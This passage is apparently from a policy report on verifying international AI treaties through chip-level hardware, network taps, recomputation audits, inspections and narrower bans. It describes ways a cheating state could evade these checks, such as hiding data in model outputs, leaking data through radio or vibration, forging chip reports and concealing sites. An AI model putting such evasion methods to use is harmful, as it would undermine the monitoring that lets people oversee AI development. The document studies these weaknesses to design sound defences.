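Software for existing chips is the fastest route, because a firmware update can reach any chip with a suitable root of trust without new hardware being manufactured. But Scher and Thiergart consider firmware licences on current chips very unlikely to be secure against a state unless cameras or other tamper-evident measures protect the machines. Inspectors would therefore still need access to the data centre.

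Retrofitting is slower but can also protect older chips. Inspectors could add a guarantee processor and an enclosure to servers already in use, or companies could add them as new servers ship. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version of FlexHEG in under two years, with mass production still to follow. They expected mass production of a simpler product, sensors that measure a chip's power draw or network traffic, to take many months to a couple of years. They assumed a few million AI chips worldwide, and the stock has grown several-fold since.

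Developing new chips takes longest but could give the best protection, because designers can put the checks inside the circuits that do the computation. It doesn't help with chips already sold, so a treaty would probably need to combine retrofits or inspections for old chips with built-in mechanisms for new ones.

### The coverage arithmetic

How quickly new silicon spreads depends on how fast the world adds computing power. Suppose the installed stock is *S* when the mechanism arrives and grows by a factor *G* each year. After *t* years the stock is *S* × *G*^*t*. If every new chip carries the mechanism and no old chip retires, the uncovered part is still *S*, so:

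covered share = 1 − *G*^(−*t*)

| Yearly growth *G* | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 56% | 70% | 80% |
| 2.3 | 57% | 81% | 92% | 96% |
| 2.6 | 62% | 85% | 94% | 98% |

The middle row matches the figure in Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* that the computing power of Nvidia's installed chips doubles every ten months. Recent growth has been somewhat faster: Epoch estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, and in November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold in a year. Epoch also finds that the amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total stock will eventually grow at that rate too.

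Rapid growth may not last until the mechanism is ready. Epoch expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026 and sees no guarantee that it will keep growing rapidly after that. The row for 1.5 in the table is therefore a reasonable guide to a slower market in the 2030s. On the table's figures, coverage would reach between 80% and 98% in the four years that Aarne, Fist and Withers allow for deployment.

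The formula optimistically assumes that every chipmaker takes part. If only a fraction *m* of new computing power carries the mechanism, the covered share is *m* times the figure in the table, so it cannot exceed *m*. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia chips account for just over 60% of the world's AI computing power. If Nvidia alone adopted the mechanism and supplied 60% of new capacity, coverage after two years at *G* = 2.3 would be 49% rather than 81%.

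It also assumes that old designs stop selling as soon as new ones ship. Epoch estimates that H100 sales began in the third quarter of 2022 but did not overtake sales of the older A100 until the second quarter of 2023. Nvidia still sold about 15,000 A100s at the end of that year. The year in which "every new chip" carries a mechanism could therefore begin more than a year after the first chip with one ships.

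The assumption that no chips retire errs in the other direction. Epoch AI puts a chip's typical lifespan at three to six years, so much of the old stock would leave service during a long rollout. But a retired chip may still work, and a cheater could buy it cheaply or keep it in storage unless someone verifies that its owner has destroyed it.

### What the older chips could still do

Even with a covered share of 81%, every chip sold before the mechanism arrived remains outside it. Epoch AI estimates that companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power, and one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 of them, according to Epoch's *AI Chip Sales*. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 20.2 million chips, but this appears to be the same total, which measures computing power rather than the number of devices.

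Koopmanschap and Barten also list the strict limits on training in four treaty proposals. MIRI's draft sets 10^24 operations, Al Ramiah and colleagues set 10^25, and Aguirre sets 10^27, as do Miotti and colleagues. If each H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a 100-day run at these limits would take about 290, 2,900 and 290,000 H100-equivalents, respectively. The chips sold by the end of 2025 could do 69 such runs at once even at the loosest limit.

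A verifier cares most about how many old chips one state could hide. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* puts the holdings of Chinese companies at roughly 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A secret run of 10^27 operations would take a quarter of that stock, and inspectors would have a good chance of noticing a gap that large. A run of 10^24 would take 1/4,000 of it. A treaty with a high limit on run size could therefore work even if some old chips were missing, but a low limit would require an almost perfect account of them.

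Each year of delay also adds to the uncovered stock. If *G* is between 1.5 and 2.3, the stock would grow from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to between 55 million and 160 million by mid-2028. By the end of 2030, when development would finish under the slower estimate, it would be between 150 million and 1.3 billion. Epoch estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, equal to a tenth of the total sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

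### Is the opportunity closing?

Ansari argues that governments can require such mechanisms only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. This leverage erodes by about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and by about 2036 in an optimistic one, though neither date comes from a model. If development starts in 2027, even the fastest schedule ends slightly after the pessimistic date. That delay matters less than it might seem, because governments need the leverage most when chipmakers first add the mechanism, which could be as early as 2028.

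Chinese chip production is one reason the opportunity might close. Some sources that Ansari reviews describe Chinese manufacturing as generations behind, while others report chips close to recent Western designs. China is still well behind in scale. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. TSMC still had a near-monopoly on making AI chips in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this concentration to last for the coming years and think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today.

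Chip production in China would mainly prevent other countries from putting the mechanism in China's chips without its consent. If China signed a treaty, it could require its factories to include the mechanism, and the other parties could inspect those factories. Growth in Chinese production therefore hurts a plan based on American pressure more than one based on mutual agreement.

Gains in algorithmic efficiency are a more serious problem, because they make chips already sold more useful to a cheater. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability halves every year. After four years, an old chip could contribute 16 times as much towards a model with that ability, even though it made up a smaller share of the world's stock. A treaty would have to keep lowering its limit, and smaller sites are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents is mostly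 detectable if nobody tries to hide it. The cooling equipment at a site with 1,000 looks like that of a hospital or a hotel.

Spreading training across sites weakens verification that relies on spotting large buildings or fast links between them. Ansari notes that the sites training INTELLECT-1 synchronised only once every 38 minutes, which left little traffic for an outsider to notice. A meter on each chip would still count the work wherever the chip was, but the verifier would find it harder to tell which chips had been used for the same model. Distributed training therefore increases both the value of chip-level hardware and the danger from chips that lack it.

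AI tools might speed up hardware development by helping engineers write specifications, lay out circuits and search designs for flaws before manufacture. They would do much less to speed up the replacement of old chips. If development takes 18 months to 4 years and deployment takes another 4 years, halving development time would reduce the total from between 5.5 and 8 years to between 4.75 and 6. Attackers would have the same tools, as the break of HAWK showed, so testing might take longer even as design got faster.

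### Who pays

Public and nonprofit bodies such as ARIA and MIRI have supported much of the work aimed at treaties, while companies such as Nvidia and TamperSec develop the parts that customers will buy.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that the whole FlexHEG programme would cost $10 million to $100 million, which is small by the industry's standards. Epoch estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is a little over $100 million a day, more than the high end of the programme's estimated cost.

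Deployment would cost far more. Petrie and Aarne think developers would ordinarily accept a 1% rise in capital spending. The industry's capital spending is near $1 trillion a year, so even that rise would be about $10 billion annually, at least 100 times the programme's cost. A research funder could therefore pay for a prototype but not for its adoption, which would depend on chipmakers, their customers and governments.

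### Signs of a stall

An engineering programme can run late without stalling, so the signs need to be tied to dates or events. Petrie and Aarne's April 2025 estimate of one to three years for a tamper-evident AI server makes April 2028 a fair deadline. Scher and Thiergart's estimate of under two years for one version of FlexHEG expired in November 2026, but it assumed an emergency effort that no government has made.

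| Sign | What would count | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed prototype dates | Nobody has shown a sealed AI server running at full power by April 2028 | Not yet present, though Petrie and Aarne's aim of deployment by 2027 now looks out of reach |
| Lapsed funding | Backers withdraw before anyone has built a complete prototype | Unclear, because ARIA's support for design studies does not show who will pay for the next stage |
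| No independent tests | Outside specialists have no device to attack, or makers refuse to supply one | Present: no public attack on an AI enclosure or a guarantee processor is known |
| No place in chip roadmaps | A new generation goes on sale without the mechanism or a way to attach it | Largely present: the protections Nvidia has announced for Vera Rubin serve its customers and do not amount to a guarantee processor |

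Chipmakers' roadmaps have the most lasting effect, because chips sold without the mechanism stay in use for years. Nvidia has recently begun shipping Rubin chips, according to Epoch, so that generation will probably lack the mechanism unless someone retrofits it. The lack of tests is easier to fix, since a maker could send a partial prototype to outside teams within months. This evidence suggests that full-scale development of the treaty hardware never began, rather than that it stalled. The clearest sign of a start would be a chipmaker's commitment to let an outside guarantee processor check the work of a named future generation of chips.

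## Treaty designs if the hardware stalls or is broken

A treaty that depends on sealed guarantee processors can't take effect until somebody builds them, and it may collapse if a state learns to open them. Other designs depend less on new hardware, but they need more inspectors and guarded buildings, or must ban less.

### Which designs depend on the hardware

The treaty design that depends most on the hardware is one that the chips enforce, which Aarne and Petrie call a ruleset-based agreement. Every important AI chip sits inside a FlexHEG enclosure, where a guarantee processor blocks any work that breaks the current rules. Governments change the rules by sending the devices an update. Aarne and Petrie discuss requiring several approvers for each update, making updates expire, and keeping a baseline set of rules as a fallback. This design needs enclosures that disable the chip when they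 detect tampering.

A verification-based agreement demands less of the hardware. The devices only report what the chips have done, and governments decide how to respond, so tamper-evident enclosures could be enough.

Either agreement would also need an international body to approve a trusted design, oversee the factories, and keep a registry of chips and data centres. Aarne and Petrie expect such a body to begin with a "better-than-nothing" interim standard based on existing technology. If two blocs of states could not agree on one design, each could make its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two processors' outputs differed. The blocs could also put one enclosure inside another, or build the enclosures for each other's chips, which would give each bloc a reason to make its enclosures hard to open. These arrangements reduce the need for trust, but they require even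 more unfinished hardware.

A treaty can instead use hardware as one of several sources of evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six layers of verification and argues that a full version of any one could verify compliance by itself.

| Layer | How it produces evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log their own activity | Untrusted suppliers, and older chips that may need replacing |
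| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip |
| Analog sensors | Readings such as power use show whether the declared work accounts for a site's full capacity | Someone must still develop the analysis and install the sensors |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
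| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The paper places FlexHEG in the network-tap layer because the guarantee processor also intercepts a chip's traffic from outside. According to the paper, the three layers based on people are likely to give some assurance with little preparation, but a cheater could probably get round the other three until research advances.

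A treaty is less fragile if it relies on several layers of verification. Suppose three independent layers would each catch half of violations. Together they would catch 87.5%, and still 75% if one layer failed completely. A treaty that relied on a single layer with a 90% chance of detection would have no way to detect violations if that layer failed. But the six layers are only partly independent. The network taps and the analog sensors may need the same small computing cluster, trusted by both sides, to analyse their data, so a flaw in that cluster could disable two layers at once. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could also fail together if a government chose only loyal staff for a secret project.

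### Checking the work without mutually trusted chips

Cankaya's 2026 system overview describes the most developed design that avoids treaty-grade chips, in which each side trusts only its own processors. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rivals could both trust, and according to Cankaya they failed at anything beyond extremely simple chips. Cankaya therefore wants researchers to put a much lower priority on developing AI chips that two rivals could trust.

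The AI chips sit in a pod of perhaps a few hundred, cut off from the outside except for a monitored data link. On that link is a network tap, a device outside the chips that records traffic. When the pod is answering users' requests, the system works like this:

1. The tap divides all the data that crosses the link into batches and computes a hash of each.
2. It sends the hashes out along an optical fibre. A splitter copies the light, so the verifier and the inspected party receive the same hashes. The inspected party checks them against its own copy of the traffic.
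3. The inspected party stores the traffic, or keeps what it needs to reproduce it, and writes a manifest that says what each stretch of data was.
4. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random and asks for the data behind them.
5. The inspected party feeds the matching data into an isolated auditing facility inside its own data centre, along with the model and settings that produced it. Both sides keep watch over the facility.
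6. At least three sets of computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, check the data against the hashes, repeat the computation, and test whether the treaty allowed the work.
7. If the computers agree, the facility releases a short result. If they don't, it releases nothing and the parties investigate.

The verifier never sees the model or the customers' data. If the inspected party can't produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check outright. If the repeated computation gives a different answer, the cause may be a false declaration or a technical fault.

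Both sides need to trust only simple optical parts, such as the splitter, which can be as basic as two fused strands of glass that an inspector can examine under a microscope. The inspected party may still worry that the verifier's tap is hiding messages in the timing or colour of its light. To guard against this, the inspected party can receive the hashes and resend them with its own laser, while another splitter lets the tap confirm that they have not changed.

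Repeating a large model's computation takes a fast AI chip, which neither side may fully trust. Cankaya proposes that a small trusted processor give this chip the inputs but withhold the output that the inspected party claimed. A compromised chip could not fake a match without access to the claimed output.

The repeated answer also has to be identical to the original. This is hard because AI chips round their results as they go, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The owner must therefore record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips, and how many requests the chips handled together. Cankaya has reproduced the rounding of one small model, Qwen3 4B, in software not built for speed.

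Checking records at random keeps the amount of repeated work small. If 300 samples contain no false report, the verifier can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the records are false, and 3,000 clean samples lower this limit to 0.1%. But in a fleet of a million chips, 0.1% of a year's work is still about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, at the rate used for earlier estimates. Ruling out 10^24 hidden operations in the recorded work with the same confidence would take about 38,000 clean samples.

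Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, might eventually replace the auditing facility. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had correctly processed 2,048 tokens, or pieces of text. At that speed, one chip could produce 3,000 proofs in 28 days, which is practical for occasional checks on a small model. But frontier models are much larger, and nobody has worked out how to reproduce AI chips' rounding efficiently inside such proofs.

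### Work that leaves no traffic

The tap records only what crosses the link, and training inside a pod might produce almost no traffic there. Three hundred chips could reach the draft MIRI treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in 100 days. A cheater would still have to get the finished model out of the pod.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a gateway that hashes all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. Internet packets contain fields that a sender can fill almost freely, so the gateway overwrites them with random numbers to keep the owner from hiding messages there. If one side chose those numbers, it could use them to send messages itself. Each side therefore commits to a secret number, both reveal theirs, and the gateway combines the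 two. The gateway also releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries less information.

The largest remaining leak is through the model's answers. If a repeated computation can differ slightly from the original, an owner can use that freedom to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. At that rate, a data centre with 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. An owner could also leak data by faking hardware failures, but only at about 1,000 bits a day. The gateway therefore depends heavily on repeating the computation exactly. Cankaya and colleagues note that some developers already run models in a way that gives identical results each time.

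Data could also bypass the cables. MIRI's survey of hidden channels cites an experiment in which ordinary memory chips sent 100,000 bits a second by radio through a 15-centimetre concrete wall. In another, vibrations carried 17 million bits a second through steel. MIRI's design uses enclosures and jamming, filters the power cables, and lets the cooling water fall through air so that it can't carry sound. The parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight racks, not including guards and inspections. Taking ten racks apart to look for hidden transmitters could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of equipment.

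Data could leak through the model's answers thousands of times faster than the few kilobits a second this design tolerates, so metal walls would achieve little until developers had solved the problem of exact repetition.

The verifier can also erase whatever a cheater has been training by filling the chips' memory with random data. It then asks for pieces of that data at unpredictable moments. If the owner had kept a secret model in that memory, some of the data would be missing or arrive late. Cankaya estimates that the process would take tens of minutes for a pod's working memory and hours for its disks.

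Most of this system is still on paper. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated the gateway's packet-cleaning software at 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. They think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. These parts also remain unbuilt or untested:

- a device that cleans traffic with fixed circuits that nobody can reprogram,
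- an auditing facility for AI work with computers from mutually distrustful parties,
- a timing test that can tell one server's memory from another's,
- the complete set of defences against hidden channels.

The system also suits the everyday use of models better than their training, even though most proposed treaties limit training. Chips in a large training run exchange enormous amounts of data, so the parties would have to put the whole cluster inside one guarded boundary or tap much faster internal links. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is testing whether splitters work at those speeds.

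Physical attack is still a problem because the verifier's taps are in the inspected party's building. Cankaya therefore assumes that guards or cameras watch them at all times. Guarding the taps is easier than protecting a secret key in each of several million chips, but this arrangement puts foreign equipment, and probably foreign staff, in a rival's data centres. The system also can't find undeclared data centres.

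### Substitutes that use little technology

Scher and Thiergart argue that more physical access can often replace missing technology. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the MIRI draft, shows how much access that might require.

Scher and colleagues' draft would first require each state to place every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared site within 120 days. Each state would also have to update its list of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Inspectors would check that the declared chips were present and could follow them in transit. Private owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. States would give up some secrecy about where their computing power is. They would also give up some security, because other states could more easily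 disable chips gathered in a few places, which Scher and colleagues count as an advantage.

On-site inspectors could also examine the work itself. Under the draft, any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The owner would have to show the code and data, under supervision, to the treaty's technical body. Such inspections can verify far more than a count of operations, but they expose commercial secrets and give a rival's officials a veto over domestic research. For military and other sensitive sites, the draft suggests more automated checks and less access for foreigners, which would again require trusted equipment.

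Inspectors can check cables without reading any code. Scher and Thiergart suggest wiring chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links out of it. The groups could run models that answer users' questions but could not efficiently train a large model together. One group working alone would take about seven and a half months to reach 10^24 operations, so inspectors would need to wipe its memory more often than that. Owners could no longer use their chips for other large jobs, such as scientific simulations that need fast links.

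Power monitoring, which Ansari rates as deployable now, helps find undeclared sites and confirm that idle machines stay idle. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts around the clock, but so do some factories and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above that size, few enough that inspectors could work through them. At 100 kilowatts, enough for 100 H100s, a site's power use looks like that of millions of ordinary commercial customers. Electricity records reveal little about a model, but using them requires a government to let outsiders see data from its power companies.

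Whistleblowers and interviews can expose what meters cannot, such as a secret site or forbidden research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so interviewing a good share of them is feasible. This only works if a state lets its citizens report on it and protects them when they do. A government that punishes disclosure could make the programme worthless while appearing to comply. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also warns that governments could abuse improved lie detectors.

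The simplest measure is to switch the chips off, which Koopmanschap and Barten regard as a reliable last resort for declared sites. Shutdown reveals nothing to inspectors about the models stored there. But it also stops all permitted uses, including medical research and services that customers depend on, and it doesn't affect chips that inspectors don't know about.

### Fitting the ban to what states can check

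If states won't accept such measures, they can still agree to a narrower ban. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Scher and colleagues attribute this omission to the difficulty of detecting underground tests. Underground testing continued, and in 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit those tests to 150 kilotons.

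An AI treaty could cover only training runs too large to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think other states could not be sure of finding a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state actively concealed it. In 100 days, such a site could perform 3.5 × 10^25 to 3.5 × 10^26 operations. A ban on runs above 10^27 operations could therefore work despite that uncertainty, unlike a ban on runs above 10^24.

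The comparison with nuclear tests is limited because better algorithms would make any activity an AI treaty left out more dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. If that continued, a hidden site with 100,000 chips could match what a run of 10^27 operations achieves today after about a year, and one with 10,000 chips could do so after about three years. A narrow treaty that left algorithm research unrestricted would therefore only delay the danger, so their draft restricts that research too, although it is even harder to verify than computing.

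States could also begin with agreements that depend little on chip hardware. Harack and colleagues judge that states can already verify many agreements to pool resources for a shared project. They judge that agreements to share chips or knowledge of AI risks can already be verified too, with political limits. These agreements would not stop a dangerous training run, but they could give officials and engineers from rival states experience of working together.

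### Three ways the hardware could fail a treaty

**If research stalls before the treaty is signed**, negotiators know what they lack. They can limit the treaty to very large runs, or keep a strict limit and accept inspectors and the consolidation of chips. Trust suffers least in this case because nobody has relied on a false assurance. A temporary compromise could become permanent, but a review date could prevent this, especially if the treaty named the hardware tests that would allow a wider ban or fewer inspections. The MIRI draft also requires its technical body to lead research on better verification and requires the parties to support that research.

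**If a flaw appears before signature**, the effect depends on whether it is in one product or in the whole approach. If another product can replace the broken one, the treaty may be delayed but keep its scope. If not, negotiators have to use more intrusive methods or ban less. Each side may also suspect that the other planted the flaw, or knew about it and hoped to sign anyway. However, the discovery shows that testing works, and no state has yet given anything up. The treaty could make ratification conditional on each government's own attack tests, and avoid relying on a single layer of verification for any important limit.

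**A flaw appears while the treaty is in force.** This is the most dangerous case, because states may have held back for years based on reports they can no longer trust. The ban still covers the same activities, but states can no longer verify part of it. Inspectors may have to enter sites that the hardware had let them stay out of, just when the two governments trust each other least. They also have little time, because a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10^26 operations in 30 days.

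The parties can't negotiate all this during the crisis, so they should settle it in the treaty beforehand. The MIRI draft has two useful provisions. Its director-general can change the limits on training immediately if inaction would create a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days without approval from the Executive Council. And if the technical body decides that current methods can't give enough assurance, owners must power off the hardware, and inspectors or other approved methods must continually confirm that it stays off.

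The thirty-day rule has a weakness: every council member has a veto, so a state that benefits from a lapse in verification could block an extension. A default that takes effect without a vote is safer, but powering off every affected data centre would be so expensive that officials might avoid admitting that a device had failed. A state might also falsely claim that a device had been broken in order to shut down its rival's data centres. A graduated default would reduce both problems. For example, each affected site might have seven days to admit inspectors and cut its fast links, and would have to power off only if it missed the deadline.

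Other clauses would limit the damage from a failure:

- Redundant layers: the treaty names a second source of evidence for each limit, such as taps and interviews alongside chip reports, and the parties practise using it before they need it.
- Agreed replacement: the parties decide in advance who approves a new device, who pays, how long installation may take, and what inspectors do meanwhile.
- Kept records: owners store their logs and traffic for a fixed period. Cankaya notes that auditors could examine old records again with newer software, which would help to settle whether anyone had exploited the flaw, unless it was in the device that made the records.
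- Dated approval: permission to rely on a device expires unless it passes a new attack test.

### Is political will the real obstacle?

All these clauses assume that governments want a treaty. Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if states implemented it today, but concede that the political will for it does not exist. On this view, better hardware would not make a treaty more likely, because governments that feared a catastrophe would accept inspectors and switch off their chips without it, and other governments would find a reason to refuse even a perfect enclosure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to deep and fairly quick international cooperation.

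The reply is that a treaty needs less political will if it demands less of governments. A government might allow a tap that releases only hashes but refuse to let a rival read its training code. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that reliable checks on chip activity would raise political will by letting permitted work continue and making monitoring cheaper. Harack and colleagues give the historical example of new ways to verify missiles towards the end of the Cold War, which widened the options for arms control and eventually made the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible.

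That example is better evidence for verification in general than for new chips. The treaty let inspectors stay permanently at the gates of former missile factories, weigh large vehicles and X-ray some of them. The change was largely in how much access the two governments would grant. The Partial Test Ban also shows that weak verification can lead to a narrower treaty rather than no treaty.

Political will seems to be the tighter constraint at present, since governments could begin with inspections and have not. But hardware could determine whether a treaty is feasible if governments became worried enough to accept some monitoring but not enough to open their laboratories or shut down their data centres. A disaster could also change a government's position within weeks, whereas new verification hardware takes years to develop. If engineers waited for political support, governments that suddenly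 became willing to sign would have only the most intrusive treaty designs available.

### What each outcome leaves open

| Signpost outcome | Designs it keeps open | Designs it rules out or postpones |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosures that disable chips survive attack, and rival states accept them | All, including rules that the chips enforce | None on technical grounds, once the devices cover enough chips |
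| Only tamper-evident enclosures survive attack | FlexHEG reports, combined with inspections and other layers | Automatic enforcement against a state that leaves the treaty |
| Nobody shows a sealed AI server at full power by April 2028 | Taps with recomputation, inspectors, gathered chips | Any FlexHEG treaty, until a prototype works |
| Attackers forge chip reports, but guarded buildings stay secure | Taps with recomputation, inspectors, limits on links between chips | Remote checks that rely on attestation alone |
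| A state can open any enclosure cheaply and without traces | Permanent guards, taps under constant watch, shutdown | FlexHEG treaties and seals that inspectors visit only occasionally |
| Taps or exact recomputation fail independent tests | Inspectors who see code and data, limits on links, shutdown | Detailed rules on AI work that also keep that work secret |
| Rival states reject each other's chips but admit inspectors | Taps with separate processors for each side, gathered chips | A single FlexHEG design made by one side |
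| Rival states refuse inspectors as well | Bans on runs too large to hide, checked by satellites and intelligence; sharing of risk information | Strict limits on training, and shutdowns that need confirmation on site |
| Large numbers of older chips remain unaccounted for | Bans with high limits, such as 10^27 operations | Bans with low limits, such as 10^24, whatever hardware new chips carry |
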